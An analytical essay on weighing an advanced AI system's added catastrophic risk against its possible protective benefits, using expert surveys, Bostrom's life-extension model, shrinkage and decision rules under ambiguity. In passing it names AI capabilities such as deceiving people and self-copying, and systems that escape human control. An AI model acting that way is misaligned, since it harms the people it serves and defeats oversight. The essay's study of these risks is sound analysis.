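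Anyone using the formula also has to apply the same definition of catastrophe to the background risk and the added risk. Ord's estimates cover extinction and irreversible collapse. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) says that disasters killing billions are probably far more likely than those outcomes. The company counts any disaster on the scale of a billion deaths, so its background risk should be higher than one based on Ord's definition. Its added risk may be higher for the same reason.

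### Why background risk could rise

Ord (2024) has since said, in *The Precipice revisited*, that some of these risks have changed. He describes climate risk as falling, because countries have made progress on emissions and scientists now think extreme warming is less likely. He sees a higher risk of nuclear war, given Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. His view of pandemic risk is mixed, because COVID-19 exposed weak institutions but also led to better vaccine technology.

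Most of the background risk in Ord's table comes from technologies that are still developing. Only a few governments have ever been able to build nuclear weapons, but McAleese worries that synthetic biology could eventually let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe, and that preventing this might require universal surveillance or far better international cooperation. If so, past experience is a poor guide to *b*. A higher *b* raises the ceiling on added risk, though the AI would still need to be good at stopping these dangers.

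AI may itself increase the background risk. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of general human ability could spread the means to make bioweapons, enable huge swarms of armed drones, or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. For a company planning the next system, those dangers are background risk, since they would exist even if the company built nothing. Developers could then keep justifying new systems by the dangers their earlier systems created. Anyone judging AI development as a whole should count these dangers as part of *a*.

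### A recent survey of AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give more recent estimates of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, each expert rated those they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

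The highest level was catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a global scale. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%.

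Adding these figures together would be a mistake. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall into either of the top two, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

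The survey figures also can't replace Ord's 10%. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so it would have counted as catastrophic on cost alone. By that standard, something other than AI causes a catastrophe in most five-year periods, and *b* would be close to 100%. If *b* were 99%, an AI with a 21.5% added risk would break even by removing just 0.3% of the background risk. The result is absurd because the formula uses the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is a useful measure only when catastrophes are rare. For common disasters, comparing expected deaths or expected cost would be better.

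In the survey, the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when they assumed that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. That halves the odds, and under the formula it would also halve the protection an AI needed to provide to break even. But Saeri and colleagues asked only about harms, so the survey contains no estimate of how much background risk AI might remove.

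### Bostrom's model of longer lives

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom accepts far higher AI risks than any of these calculations allow, because he counts a different benefit, much longer lives for people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that if superintelligence goes well, rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average.

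Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if it succeeded. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If success would bring only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, *x* would have to be below 33%.

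These thresholds rest on the assumption that life extension will work if people survive the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of working, and that people otherwise live the usual 40 more years. Average remaining life after a safe arrival is then 108 years, and the threshold is about 63%. With a 1% chance, the threshold is about 25%. The possible gain is so large that even someone who thinks life extension very unlikely would get a high threshold.

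| Assumption | Highest risk of death that doesn't lower life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain to work | 97% |
| 1,400 years, 5% chance of working | 63% |
| 60 years, certain to work | 33% |
| 1,400 years, 1% chance of working | 25% |

The thresholds also depend on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as one lived next year. Bostrom considers discounting future years by 3% annually, which lowers the 97% threshold in his simple model to about 44% because most of the 1,400 years are far away.

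None of this is a protective benefit in the sense of lowering the risk of catastrophe. An AI might have a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise cure ageing, but do nothing about pandemics or war. With a background risk of 10%, it would raise the total chance of catastrophe to 28%, but it would also raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,120. A person could reasonably want that gamble, but not on the grounds that it makes humanity safer. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that superintelligence could reduce other global dangers, but the 97% figure doesn't depend on that.

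### Objections to the model

Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it treats extinction as a loss of about 40 years of life for each person now alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this strange because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. A commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

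Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true of government spending, but a government can put its own citizens first and still think extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

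Another commenter tested how much the results depend on this assumption. In one of Bostrom's models, AI starts with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The best launch date is eight months away, and life expectancy is 1,120 years. The commenter added a modest concern for future generations by supposing that people would give up a tenth of those years for their sake. This moved the best launch date to eleven years away, which on the model's figures lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

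Existing people may also want things that the model leaves out. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, suggested that they want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom answered that concern for one's children is a reason to wait but concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

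Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Bostrom, who had compared building it to risky heart surgery, told his forum critics that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but that working out the trade-offs could still help. The comparison is weak on this point because a heart patient risks only their own life, whereas a company that builds superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse consent.

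Another objection is that the 97% threshold would permit a deal that almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom says in a footnote that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, it would be barely acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this model, which shows only when life expectancy rises. He also said that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to progress. Häggström still worries that policymakers will treat the paper as a recommendation, although Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

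The averages can also hide who benefits. One commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the treatment. With eight billion people alive, that would raise average life expectancy by about four and a half hours, and the risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000.

Several commenters objected that the model offers a choice between superintelligence and nothing, when ordinary medical research, less autonomous AI, or people with enhanced intelligence might lengthen lives without the same danger. This is the separability argument again. If other medicine could give people 1,000 years, superintelligence would add only 400, and Bostrom's threshold would fall from 97% to 29%. The paper considers such a breakthrough and concludes that it could justify waiting much longer, but as one critic pointed out, it never estimates how likely the breakthrough is.

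Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but noted that it has been slow so far. He thought AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He also said that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, even a view that counts only existing people would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" of AI development.

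## Whether weak evidence justifies a further discount

A regulator who has an estimate of a benefit must still decide whether to count it in full when the evidence for it is weak. For example, doctors might have a choice of two drugs to treat a new and deadly disease. They have used both for years against other illnesses and know that each kills 1% of the people who take it. Each drug should also save 2% of patients with the new disease. Trials have measured this benefit for one drug. Nobody has run a trial of the other, and researchers infer its benefit from a theory of how the disease kills.

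Most doctors would probably choose the tested drug, and they could cite the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report a preliminary finding that patients on two of the drugs died of heart-rhythm problems 3.6 times as often as patients on placebo. Over about ten months, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died of any cause, compared with 3.5% on placebo, according to Wiki Journal Club. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, so the theory failed only in assuming that this would prevent deaths.

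That history is a good reason to distrust a 2% saving taken directly from a theory, but a much weaker reason to distrust an expected saving of 2% that already allows for the theory being wrong. Much of the disagreement about discounting comes from people using the same number for both.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Suppose researchers give the theory a 50% chance of being right. The untested drug will save 4% of patients if the theory is right and nobody if it is wrong. The drug is therefore expected to save 2% of patients, a figure already halved to account for doubt about the theory. A doctor who halves it again because there has been no trial counts the same doubt twice and wrongly concludes that the drug will save no more people than it kills.

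The philosopher Amanda Askell illustrates the point with two coins in *The Moral Value of Information* (2017). One is untested and might be biased either way, while the other has landed heads about half the time in a million flips. The chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both, but the two estimates differ in how easily new evidence would change them, which Askell calls their resilience. If every possible bias of the untested coin is equally likely, five heads in a row should raise its chance of another to about 86%, while the same run from the well-tested coin should change almost nothing. But anyone who has to bet on the next flip without testing the coins first has no financial reason to prefer either.

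GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects the view that once you have adjusted a probability for your uncertainty, you should simply act on it, because that view treats alike two cases that intuitively seem very different. It argues instead that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. That may be sensible when they suspect they have adjusted too little, but if they have adjusted enough, the intuition needs some other support.

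### How much evidence there is

The economist John Maynard Keynes offered possible support for a further discount in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He distinguished the probability of a claim, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from the *weight* of the evidence, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared drawing a ball from an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white balls with drawing from one that holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the evidence for that answer has more weight when the proportions are known.

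Keynes asked whether someone choosing between two actions with equal probabilities of success should prefer the one whose probability rests on more evidence. He called the question "highly perplexing" but leaned towards yes. He thought there was a good deal to be said for choosing, other things being equal, the action that carries the least risk and whose results we know most about.

Keynes sketched a coefficient for how much weak evidence should count against an option, 2*pw* / [(1 + *q*)(1 + *w*)], where *p* is the probability of success, *q* is the probability of failure and *w* is the weight of the evidence, with a maximum of 1. For an even chance of success, the coefficient falls from 0.33 at full weight to 0.22 at half weight. But he offered it only as a convention, and doubted that a more complicated function of the probability would solve the problem. He also had no general way to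 measure *w*.

Keynes kept some interest in the idea. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) cites his later remark that it would be foolish to rely heavily on matters that are "very uncertain", by which he did not mean very improbable. In a footnote, he referred readers back to his chapter on weight.

Keynes's distinction supports the critic of the AI company less than it might seem to, because he noted that evidence has the same weight for a claim as for its denial. If we know little about whether AI will prevent a pandemic, we know equally little about whether it will fail to. Having little evidence is therefore no reason to expect less protection than the estimate. A regulator could still prefer well-understood risks, but would need to defend that as a preference about how to act.

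*Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (Askell, 2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from low resilience. In Askell's example, doctors have well-tested treatments that give patients an average of five more years of life. A new drug will give either two years or ten, with equal probability, for an expected gain of six. If a trial showed that the drug gives only two, doctors would return to the old treatments, and each later patient would gain three years. Because this happens half the time, the trial adds an average of 1.5 years per later patient, which outweighs its cost if there are enough patients. Askell concludes that when expected values are equal, people should generally prefer to invest in the option with less evidence, because they can learn from it.

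Her argument depends on people being able to learn the answer without great loss and then use it. A failed drug trial loses some money and perhaps some lives. If the only way to discover whether a superintelligence prevents pandemics is to build one, the experiment carries whatever risk the superintelligence adds, and a bad result may leave nobody to act on it. Her reasoning supports testing an AI drug-design tool in an ordinary outbreak much better than it supports building a superintelligence to see what happens.

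### Why a raw estimate is too trusting

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different case against taking estimates at face value. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he objected to multiplying several rough guesses about a charity and treating the result as its expected value. People who do this argue that the result is as likely to be too low as too high. By their method, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if a wild guess suggests that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two people.

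Karnofsky argued that a rough estimate becomes an expected value only when someone combines it with a *prior*, meaning what they had reason to believe before they saw the estimate. His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, whose formula when he wrote in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored only 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. The first beer scored lower because three reviews weren't enough to show that it was much better than average, not because the site penalised obscurity.

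Toby Ord, whose risk estimates appear above, agreed with this part in the comments. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on another, because the population average is 100 and extreme scores are usually partly luck. But Ord thought Karnofsky had conflated two issues, since people can choose the option with the highest expected value and still calculate expected values badly. On his reading, the argument supports correcting a raw estimate but gives no reason to discount one that has already been corrected.

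Karnofsky distrusted most attempts to write down a prior, and preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had worked out the mathematics for the post, and he agreed that the formula was more useful for showing that a raw estimate misleads than for producing a precise replacement. This caution is reasonable for AI too, but a regulator who relies on intuition still has a prior, and others will find it harder to check than a written one.

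### The optimizer's curse

Raw estimates become more misleading when people use them to choose between options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. Some options look better than they are by chance, and choosing the best estimate favours those options.

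With three equally good options and independent, equally noisy estimates, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the noise. With thirty such options, the figure is about two. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard error apart. In that case, people picked the best option 73% of the time.

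A regulator who only approves or refuses plans can suffer from the same curse. Suppose a hundred AI plans would each leave total risk exactly as it is, but the estimates of their net effects have a standard error of five percentage points. About fifty plans will look protective by luck, and the regulator will approve them. Their estimates will promise an average reduction of four points, and the true reduction will be zero. (Developers make a similar selection earlier, since those with the rosiest estimates are the most likely to go ahead.)

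The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is a problem of over-optimism about the chosen option, not of bad decisions. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports a compatible result for experiments that compare treatments. Correcting the estimates often helps to forecast how well the winner will do, though no correction worked best in every setting. The uncorrected estimates did well at picking the winner, but in the paper's basic setup, outcomes are equally noisy for every treatment.

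When some estimates are much noisier than others, taking them at face value can lead to bad choices. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated thirty charitable projects whose true effects came from the same distribution, with an average of zero lives saved and a standard deviation of 100. Half were "grounded" projects, with a typical estimation error of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with an error of 200. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as always choosing the highest estimate.

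The speculative projects in this model were no worse than the grounded ones. They won because noisier estimates produce more very high scores. titotal warns that the result would change if speculative projects had better or more varied true effects, which is what many supporters of AI believe about its benefits.

### Working the correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves a noisy estimate towards what people believed before it, and moves it further the noisier it is. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the adjusted estimate is:

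*w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior mean, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of true effects under the prior, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. In titotal's simulation, *w* was 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative project needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally. After that correction, the simulated evaluator picked the better of the best-looking grounded project and the best-looking speculative one about 75% of the time.

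Suppose a regulator estimates two effects of an AI system on catastrophic risk, in percentage points. The protective benefit is −5 with an error of 10, and the added risk is +3 with an error of 2. Adding them gives −2, so the system looks protective. Suppose also that the regulator's prior for each effect has a mean of 0 and a spread of 3.

For the benefit, *w* is 9 / (9 + 100), or about 0.08, which shrinks −5 to −0.4. For the added risk, *w* is 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69, which shrinks +3 to +2.1. The net change is now about +1.7, so the system looks dangerous. The regulator applied the same rule to both estimates, but the benefit shrank far more because its estimate was much noisier.

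But if the regulator had good reason, before seeing this estimate, to expect systems of this kind to cut background risk by four points, the prior mean would be −4. With the same spread, the adjusted benefit would be −4.1 and the net change about −2, almost the same as the result from simple addition.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Added risk | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −5 | +3 | −2 |
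| Both priors centred on 0 | −0.4 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Benefit prior centred on −4 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −2.0 |

The evidence is equally weak in the last two rows. When an estimate is noisy, the regulator's expected benefit stays close to the prior mean, so it shrinks to zero only if the prior mean was zero. With these figures, the system breaks even when the prior mean for the benefit is about −1.8. The regulator and the managers could agree that the new estimate is nearly worthless and still disagree about the system, because one of them expected AI to help and the other did not.

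The result also depends on which quantity the regulator shrinks. Applying a prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 3 to the combined figure of −2 gives about −0.2, so the system looks very slightly protective again. This method is worse because combining the estimates first discards the information that one is much more precise than the other.

A flat discount has a similar weakness. Karnofsky criticised people who multiply a suspicious estimate by 10% or 20% without asking whether that suits the quality of the estimate, the strength of the prior and how far apart the two are. Halving the benefit, as a regulator did in the opening example, is right if the prior is centred on zero and the estimate's error equals the prior's spread. If the spread is 3, halving keeps far too much of the benefit when the error is 10 and far too little when it is 1.

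Better evidence can restore some of the weight. Averaging four independent estimates, each with an error of 10, reduces the error to 5 and raises *w* from 0.08 to about 0.26. Four estimates that all assume governments will distribute a new drug quickly are not independent, so averaging them would help much less.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for extreme claims. Karnofsky considered an estimate of size *X* with an error that is also *X*, and a prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1), so once *X* exceeds 1, larger estimates count for less. An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Ord objected that the normal distribution is wrong for such cases. If enormous effects are rare but much more common than a normal distribution implies, an enormous estimate may deserve much more weight. Claims that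 AI would end most pandemics and wars are extreme in this way, and there are few past cases to show how common such effects are.

### Which prior

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that corrections of this kind are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so when people correct results they have selected. They studied online experiments at Meta, where the company can learn from many earlier tests, but nobody has a comparable record of superintelligences.

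Zero is the simplest prior mean, and titotal uses it in the simulation, where the true effects average zero. A regulator might like it because managers would have to produce evidence before getting any credit, but it is still a claim about the world. Under a normal prior centred on zero, an AI built to fight disease is as likely to raise background risk as to lower it. Some might defend that because a model that designs drugs can also design poisons, but others might answer that better medicine usually saves lives and that the danger of poisons belongs under added risk.

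The record of earlier protective technologies would give a less arbitrary prior, but someone has to decide which technologies to include. Karnofsky faced the same difficulty with a charity that treats intestinal worms, which he could have compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. People tend to remember successes such as smallpox vaccine and antibiotics, and a list of only those would overstate how well protective technologies work. A fair list would also include vaccines that failed and warning systems that people ignored.

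Medicine has some records that include the failures. US regulators approve some cancer drugs early because they improve a measure, such as tumour size, that is thought to predict longer life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 such approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular use of a drug. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30, while the effect of the other 33 was unknown. Leaving out the unknowns, 47% showed a survival benefit. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a less encouraging analysis of approvals from 2008 to 2012, about two-thirds of which rested on such substitute measures. After four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved that way either had shown no gain in survival or had unknown effects on it.

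This record could change the choice between the two drugs. If the untested drug's 2% is only what the theory predicts, and such predictions come true about half the time, its expected saving is about 1%, the same as the deaths it causes. Any chance that the drug does harm in some new way, as the heart drugs did, would make it worse than no treatment. The tested drug would then be clearly better. But if the researchers had already accounted for this record in their 2%, the doctor should not discount it again.

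The record of cancer drugs is a useful warning that improving one step often fails to produce the final benefit. AI-designed drugs have that problem, and so do plans to prevent wars by giving leaders better advice. But cancer drugs are a poor match for AI's protective benefits in other ways, because their record doesn't show how often a new technology made a global catastrophe less likely, only how often a drug helped.

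A broader candidate for the prior is technology's general effect on catastrophic risk. Ord's table counts against the managers here, because nearly all the risk in it is human-made, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth models are more encouraging. But this prior would be for the net change in risk, which already includes the dangers technology creates. Technology's overall record looks bad partly because of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so a regulator who used that record to discount AI's protective benefit, and then added AI's direct risk separately, would be counting technology's dangers twice.

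Weak methods can also push estimates in a known direction. Savovic, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials*, examined 2,815 medical trials and found that those with poor or unclear randomisation exaggerated treatment effects, making the odds ratios (a standard measure of effect) about 9% more favourable on average. A measured bias like this justifies a discount even without a sceptical prior. But 9% is much smaller than the discount of half or more that critics of speculative benefits sometimes want, and it comes from comparing weak trials with better ones. Nobody can measure the exaggeration in forecasts about superintelligence that way until some of those forecasts have come true or failed.

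### When the discount is already in the number

A regulator who receives an estimate needs to know how the managers arrived at it. If they multiplied the chances of success at each step, from detecting a virus to distributing a drug, they have allowed for some ways of failing. They may still have been too optimistic about each step, which the regulator could check by asking how often comparable steps have succeeded. One test of the estimate is whether the managers would expect many estimates like it to be right on average. If they would expect results to fall short, they should lower the estimate until they no longer would.

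titotal gives an example from GiveWell of how easily discounts pile up. The case for treating intestinal worms as a way to raise people's incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment, with results that some critics find implausibly large. GiveWell therefore multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top, because the 0.13 already allows for the experiment having been lucky.

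If the managers' five points were a well-formed expectation, a regulator would need a reason other than weak evidence about the size of the effect to count only half of them. Some people are averse to unknown probabilities, and others think it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them. Either view might justify extra caution, but neither is a reason to expect a benefit smaller than five points.

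The estimate of added risk needs the same examination. Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI is his overall judgement, so cutting it because nobody has seen such a catastrophe would probably count that doubt twice. A risk figure calculated by multiplying rough guesses is closer to a raw estimate, and people who would shrink a benefit calculated that way should shrink the risk too. In the worked example, the added risk kept most of its size because its error was only 2, but few estimates of the chance that AI kills a billion people are precise enough to justify an error that small. If the errors were swapped, with 10 for the added risk and 2 for the benefit, and both priors were centred on zero, the benefit would shrink to −3.5 and the added risk to +0.2, which would make the system look clearly protective.

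Zero is an odd mean for a prior about added risk, though. The probability that an AI directly causes a catastrophe can't be negative, so any prior that gives the danger some chance of being real must have a mean above zero. With the errors still reversed, a prior mean of +4 would put the estimated added risk at +3.9 and the net change at about +0.5, which is slightly unfavourable. Zero is easier to defend as the mean for the protective effect, because an AI meant to reduce background risk might raise it instead.

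Shrinkage can also raise an estimate of risk. Ord pointed out that when a raw estimate is below average, the adjusted figure should be higher. Suppose a company runs a few safety tests and estimates that its system adds a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, but there is good reason to expect about 4% from similar systems. If the tests have an error of 4 percentage points and the prior has a spread of 3, the adjusted risk is about 2.7%. A regulator who distrusts weak evidence should then count more than five times the risk the company reported.

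## When neither side has a reliable probability

The choice of prior can determine whether an AI system looks protective or dangerous, and a regulator may have no good reason to choose one prior over another for an unprecedented technology. The regulator then faces *deep uncertainty*, meaning the evidence does not support any single probability, or even a full list of possible outcomes.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the risks of the most advanced AI, separates the two parts of that definition. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot even think of all the events that matter. The paper argues that advanced AI involves both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise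 notes that people dispute both how an AI catastrophe would unfold and the numbers in each scenario.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets either that the next marble drawn will be red or that it will be blue, and wins $100 if the bet is correct. Many people choose red. The player then chooses between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", and many choose "blue or yellow".

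The economist Daniel Ellsberg published this puzzle in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), no single set of odds can justify both choices. Someone who prefers red to blue must think red is more likely, but someone who prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think blue is more likely, because yellow wins either way. Both popular bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*.

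Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers them a bet knows more about it than they do. That suspicion would be reasonable towards a company that estimates the benefits of its own product, but someone could distrust the source without minding ambiguity.

A set of probabilities can describe the player's beliefs. Instead of picking one probability for blue, the player keeps every figure from zero to two-thirds. The Encyclopedia compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. People often summarise the set as a range. For example, an evaluator in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives false information, instead of 40%.

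Separate ranges for blue and yellow leave out how the two probabilities are related, though. Each can be anywhere from zero to two-thirds, but they must add up to two-thirds because blue and yellow together make up sixty marbles, so any committee member who thinks blue is likely must think yellow is unlikely.

### Whether high risk and high benefit go together

The same gap matters for AI. Suppose experts agree only that a system would add between 1 and 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and remove between 0 and 8 points of a 10% background risk. Subtracting the benefit from the added risk gives a net change of anywhere from −7 to +20 points, but this range assumes that any added risk could occur with any benefit.

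| What drives both figures | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 1 − 8 = −7 | 20 − 0 = +20 |
| How capable the system is | 1 − 0 = +1 | 20 − 8 = +12 |
| Whether people can control it | 1 − 8 = −7 | 20 − 0 = +20 |

If both figures depend on capability, a more powerful system does more harm and more good. When the two rise in step, the system makes the world more dangerous at every level of capability. The experts then no longer disagree about whether to build it, even though they are still very unsure of both figures.

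If AI's direct risks and protective benefits both depend on whether it stays under control, the net effect can again fall anywhere in the full range. A system that follows its makers' intentions adds little risk and can be used against pandemics, while one that escapes control adds a lot of risk and protects nobody. Bostrom's protective claims fit this case because they apply only to aligned superintelligence.

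Both influences probably operate, and risk and benefit need not rise at the same rate. A moderately capable system might add 3 percentage points of risk and remove 6, for a net reduction of 3, even if a more powerful one would do more harm than good. So the regulator needs the panel to report how the two ranges are linked, as well as the ranges themselves.

### Rules for choosing without a probability

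Assume for now that refusing the system leaves total risk exactly where it is, at a net change of zero.

Under the most cautious of the main rules, the regulator finds each option's worst expected result across the set of probabilities, then picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) link this rule to a 1989 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. It leads to the popular bets in Ellsberg's urn, since the chance of blue could be zero but the chance of red is always a third. Here the worst case is +20 for the system and zero for refusal, so the regulator refuses.

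*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. Under this rule, the regulator would still refuse if the range ran from −7 to only +0.1. The paper also cites a result that people who follow the rule may sometimes have to pay to avoid free information, which would be an odd policy for a regulator with little evidence.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If α is the weight on the worst case, the system scores 20α − 7(1 − α), and the regulator approves it when the score is below zero. That requires α to be below about 26%. But the evidence about AI gives a regulator no basis for choosing how pessimistic to be, and the rule ignores every estimate between the extremes. If one more expert joined the panel and thought the added risk could be 40%, the threshold would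 fall to about 15%, even if nobody else changed their mind.

Other rules allow that neither option is better. Under *maximality*, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. Approval is better if the net change is −7 and refusal is better if it is +20, so both are acceptable. This differs from a tie because a slight improvement in one option would break a tie. If the company improved its design and the range became −8 to +19, both options would still be acceptable.

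Mogensen describes a related rule, the liberal rule, which accepts an option only if it is best according to at least one probability in the set. This rule can differ from maximality when there are more than two options. Suppose a restricted version of the system would change total risk by −1 if control succeeds and +4 if control fails. Maximality allows this version because it beats refusal if control succeeds and the full system if control fails. But whatever the chance that control fails, either the full system or refusal does better, so the liberal rule excludes it. A regulator who wants to choose the restricted version as a hedge would therefore have to reject the liberal rule.

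Maximality has its own problems. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines offering someone two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but maximality allows someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for the claim to decline both. Vinding objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that the verdict can also depend on exactly where someone draws the boundary of the set. In the capability case, every expert favours refusal, but adding one who thinks the system would change total risk by −3 would make approval acceptable too.

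| Rule | Net change from −7 to +20 | Net change from +1 to +12 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hurwicz's mixture | Approve only if α is below 26% | Refuse |
| Maximality or the liberal rule | Either is acceptable | Refuse |

The rules agree in the last column because the system does worse than refusal on every estimate. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case rule, maximality and the liberal rule (which they call E-admissibility) all reject an option that does worse than another on every estimate. Finding out whether capability or control links the two figures may therefore settle more than arguing about which rule is right.

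### Whether aversion to ambiguity favours restraint

Refusing a novel AI system also leaves people with unknown odds, because much of the background risk comes from technologies that people are still developing. So far the example has fixed that risk at 10% and given refusal a net change of exactly zero, which may make refusal seem the right choice to people who dislike unknown odds.

Doctors face the same problem. In a theoretical analysis, *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) found that doctors who are averse to ambiguity are less inclined to treat when the treatment's effects are unclear, but more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is unclear. In the AI case, the background risk corresponds to the possible illness, and the AI system corresponds to the treatment.

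Suppose the background risk of catastrophe is between 5% and 30%. The system has up to a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, but if it doesn't, it reliably removes three-quarters of the background risk. The worst case is then 30% without the system and 26% with it, so even the worst-case rule favours approval. If the system might remove none of the background risk, the worst case with it rises to 44%, and the rule favours refusal again.

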